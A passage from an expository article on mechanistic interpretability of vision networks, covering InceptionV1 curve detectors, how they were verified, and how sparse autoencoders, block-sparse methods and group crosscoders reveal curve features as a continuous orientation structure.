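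The network also learned faster from labels when it started with the fitted layers rather than random weights, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the numbers within each principal component. Freezing the first five layers after fitting had little effect on classification, whereas freezing them at random weights reduced accuracy considerably. Chowers and Weiss's deep VGG networks could compensate for one random layer, but evidently not for five.

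### What the wavelets supply in advance

The wavelets are already local and oriented, so the experiment can't show that covariance produces these properties. Taking the magnitude also gives each oriented filter the same output for an edge and its negative, as in the |w·x| example. Covariances between these magnitudes show which orientations and colours tend to be strong in the same photographs, information that the pixel covariance doesn't contain.

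Passi and colleagues cite research in which the principal components of Gaussian-windowed patches together spanned Gabor-like filters. They suggest that second-order statistics may therefore be sufficient after windowing. But the window makes the filters local, and the statistics determine only the pattern inside the window.

The untrained network has the same wavelets, so the increase from 0.68 to 0.87 comes from fitting the channel mixing. Measuring the wavelets' contribution would require a network with random spatial filters and fitted principal components.

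### Units that compare two regions

Some units in early layers depend on image properties that the pixel covariance can't describe. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports 15 units in mixed3a, the fourth of InceptionV1's five early layers, that appear to detect fine detail on one side and a smooth region on the other.

A simple version of such a unit sums |f| over the left half of its receptive field and subtracts the sum over the right half, where f is the response of a high-frequency filter. In stationary images the two sums have the same average, so the unit's mean response is zero. The variance depends on how unevenly detail is distributed within the patches. Evenly textured patches give values near zero, while patches that are half smooth and half busy give large ones, even if both sets have the same power spectrum.

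### The checks behind "curve detector"

The best-studied units of this kind are ten in mixed3b, the next layer of InceptionV1. Each responds most strongly to curved lines at a different orientation. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) report that brightness, colour and texture have little effect on these units. A single linear filter on pixels cannot behave this way, because its response changes sign when light and dark are reversed.

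The researchers tested the label in several ways. A program that optimised images to activate these units always produced curves, even when the researchers rewarded it for varied images. For one unit, Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs into four groups without seeing the activations: curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way, and unrelated images. He sampled the photographs evenly across the range of activation so that the rare strong activations were well represented. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves.

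This unit is active for only 11% of patches, and usually weakly. Most patches with curves also produced weak or no activation, partly because clear curves are rare and partly, the researchers suspect, because of labelling errors. They therefore weighted each patch by its activation, and curves and imperfect curves then accounted for 55% of the total. Cammarata had missed faint curves in many of the remaining patches, but the size of the remainder shows how much the label depends on strong activations.

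Photographs can also mislead because objects and shapes occur together. Many of the patches that activated the unit most showed clocks. To find out which part of the image was responsible, the researchers multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight. These products and the bias add up exactly to the unit's response before the ReLU, and the largest products lay along the curve.

Drawings provided a more controlled test. Simple curves raised the unit's response to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Angles activated it less, but the response increased as the researchers rounded off the corner. Straight edges activated it only weakly. One weakness was that barely visible changes to a curve could shift the response by several standard deviations.

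In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues set an artificial network's weights by hand, using what they had learned about how the trained network builds its curve detectors. The hand-made units responded to drawn curves similarly to the trained ones, over a range of sizes and orientations. This shows that the proposed mechanism can produce these responses, at least for simple drawings.

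### The missing curve detectors

The ten units leave gaps between their preferred orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for the missing orientations in combinations of units. She used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates the activations a at one position by

a ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ.

Here b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a learned direction in the space of activations, and fᵢ is the non-negative strength of feature i. As in sparse coding, training minimises a squared error plus a penalty on the strengths, but a small network calculates the strengths in a single step.

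Gorton collected activations from ten positions in each ImageNet training image, favouring positions with strong activations. For mixed3b, she used only the group of units with 5×5 filters and allowed eight times as many features as units. When she tested the features on drawn curves, some closely matched the known curve detectors and others filled several of the gaps.

Another unit had puzzled earlier researchers because it responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder represented it mainly with two single-curve features and one double-curve feature. A stronger penalty weakened the double-curve feature and strengthened the single-curve ones, so whether the autoencoder represents the two curves with one feature or two depends partly on the penalty.

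Gorton describes the paper as a very early report that gives examples rather than a systematic survey. She later found that many features extend beyond the 5×5 group. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in that group, so an autoencoder trained on the group alone misses some features.

### Counting features on a circle

The number of curve features also depends on the size of the autoencoder, because orientation is continuous. Suppose each orientation corresponds to a point on a circle of radius 1, and the autoencoder represents each point with the nearest of n evenly spaced directions. The largest squared error is sin²(180°/n), or 15% for 8 directions, 4% for 16 and 1% for 32. A larger autoencoder can always reduce the error by using more directions.

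Trained autoencoders do this in practice. In an experiment with points on a circle, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that dozens of features could share the circle before the loss stopped improving. According to the paper, an autoencoder might use its capacity to divide up a common feature like this while missing rarer ones. Finding 30 curve features instead of ten therefore doesn't mean the network has 30 separate curve detectors.

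Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replaced single directions with blocks of directions. Their method limits how many blocks are active at once but lets the activations vary freely within an active block. One 16-dimensional block covered all the curve orientations in InceptionV1. They conclude that the original units and Gorton's features are partial views of a single continuous structure.

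As a drawn curve rotated through 360°, the block's output followed a closed path. The researchers split this path into waves that repeat once, twice and three times per rotation, which accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second wave is the same for a curve and its 180° rotation, which could explain why curve units in earlier layers respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way.

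Several waves don't by themselves show that the network uses one structure instead of many separate detectors. Ten units with identical bump-shaped tuning curves, spaced evenly around the circle, would also produce waves at several frequencies, for the same reason that stationary images have waves as principal components. The single block describes the curve family more compactly, but the separate units still exist in the network, and later layers take their activations directly as input.

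### Telling curves from lines by symmetry

A straight line looks the same after half a turn, unlike a curve. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) uses this difference to characterise features without hand-labelled images. Gorton showed InceptionV1 each photograph in 16 rotations and a mirror image of each, for 32 versions in total. She then trained a modified sparse autoencoder to predict the activations for all 32 versions from the activations for the original alone.

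Each feature has one direction for every version of the image, and comparing these directions reveals the feature's symmetry. The directions for a straight-line feature matched after a 180° rotation, while those for curve features matched only after 360°. The method also grouped features into families that mostly agreed with those Olah's group had defined by hand.

Similar features appear in vision transformers, a newer type of image network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) identified curve features in these networks and measured their responses to drawn curves at different angles. For each angle, it recorded the highest activation over all positions and curvatures. These measurements show which orientations activate a feature most, but not whether it responds more strongly to a curve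 than to a straight line.
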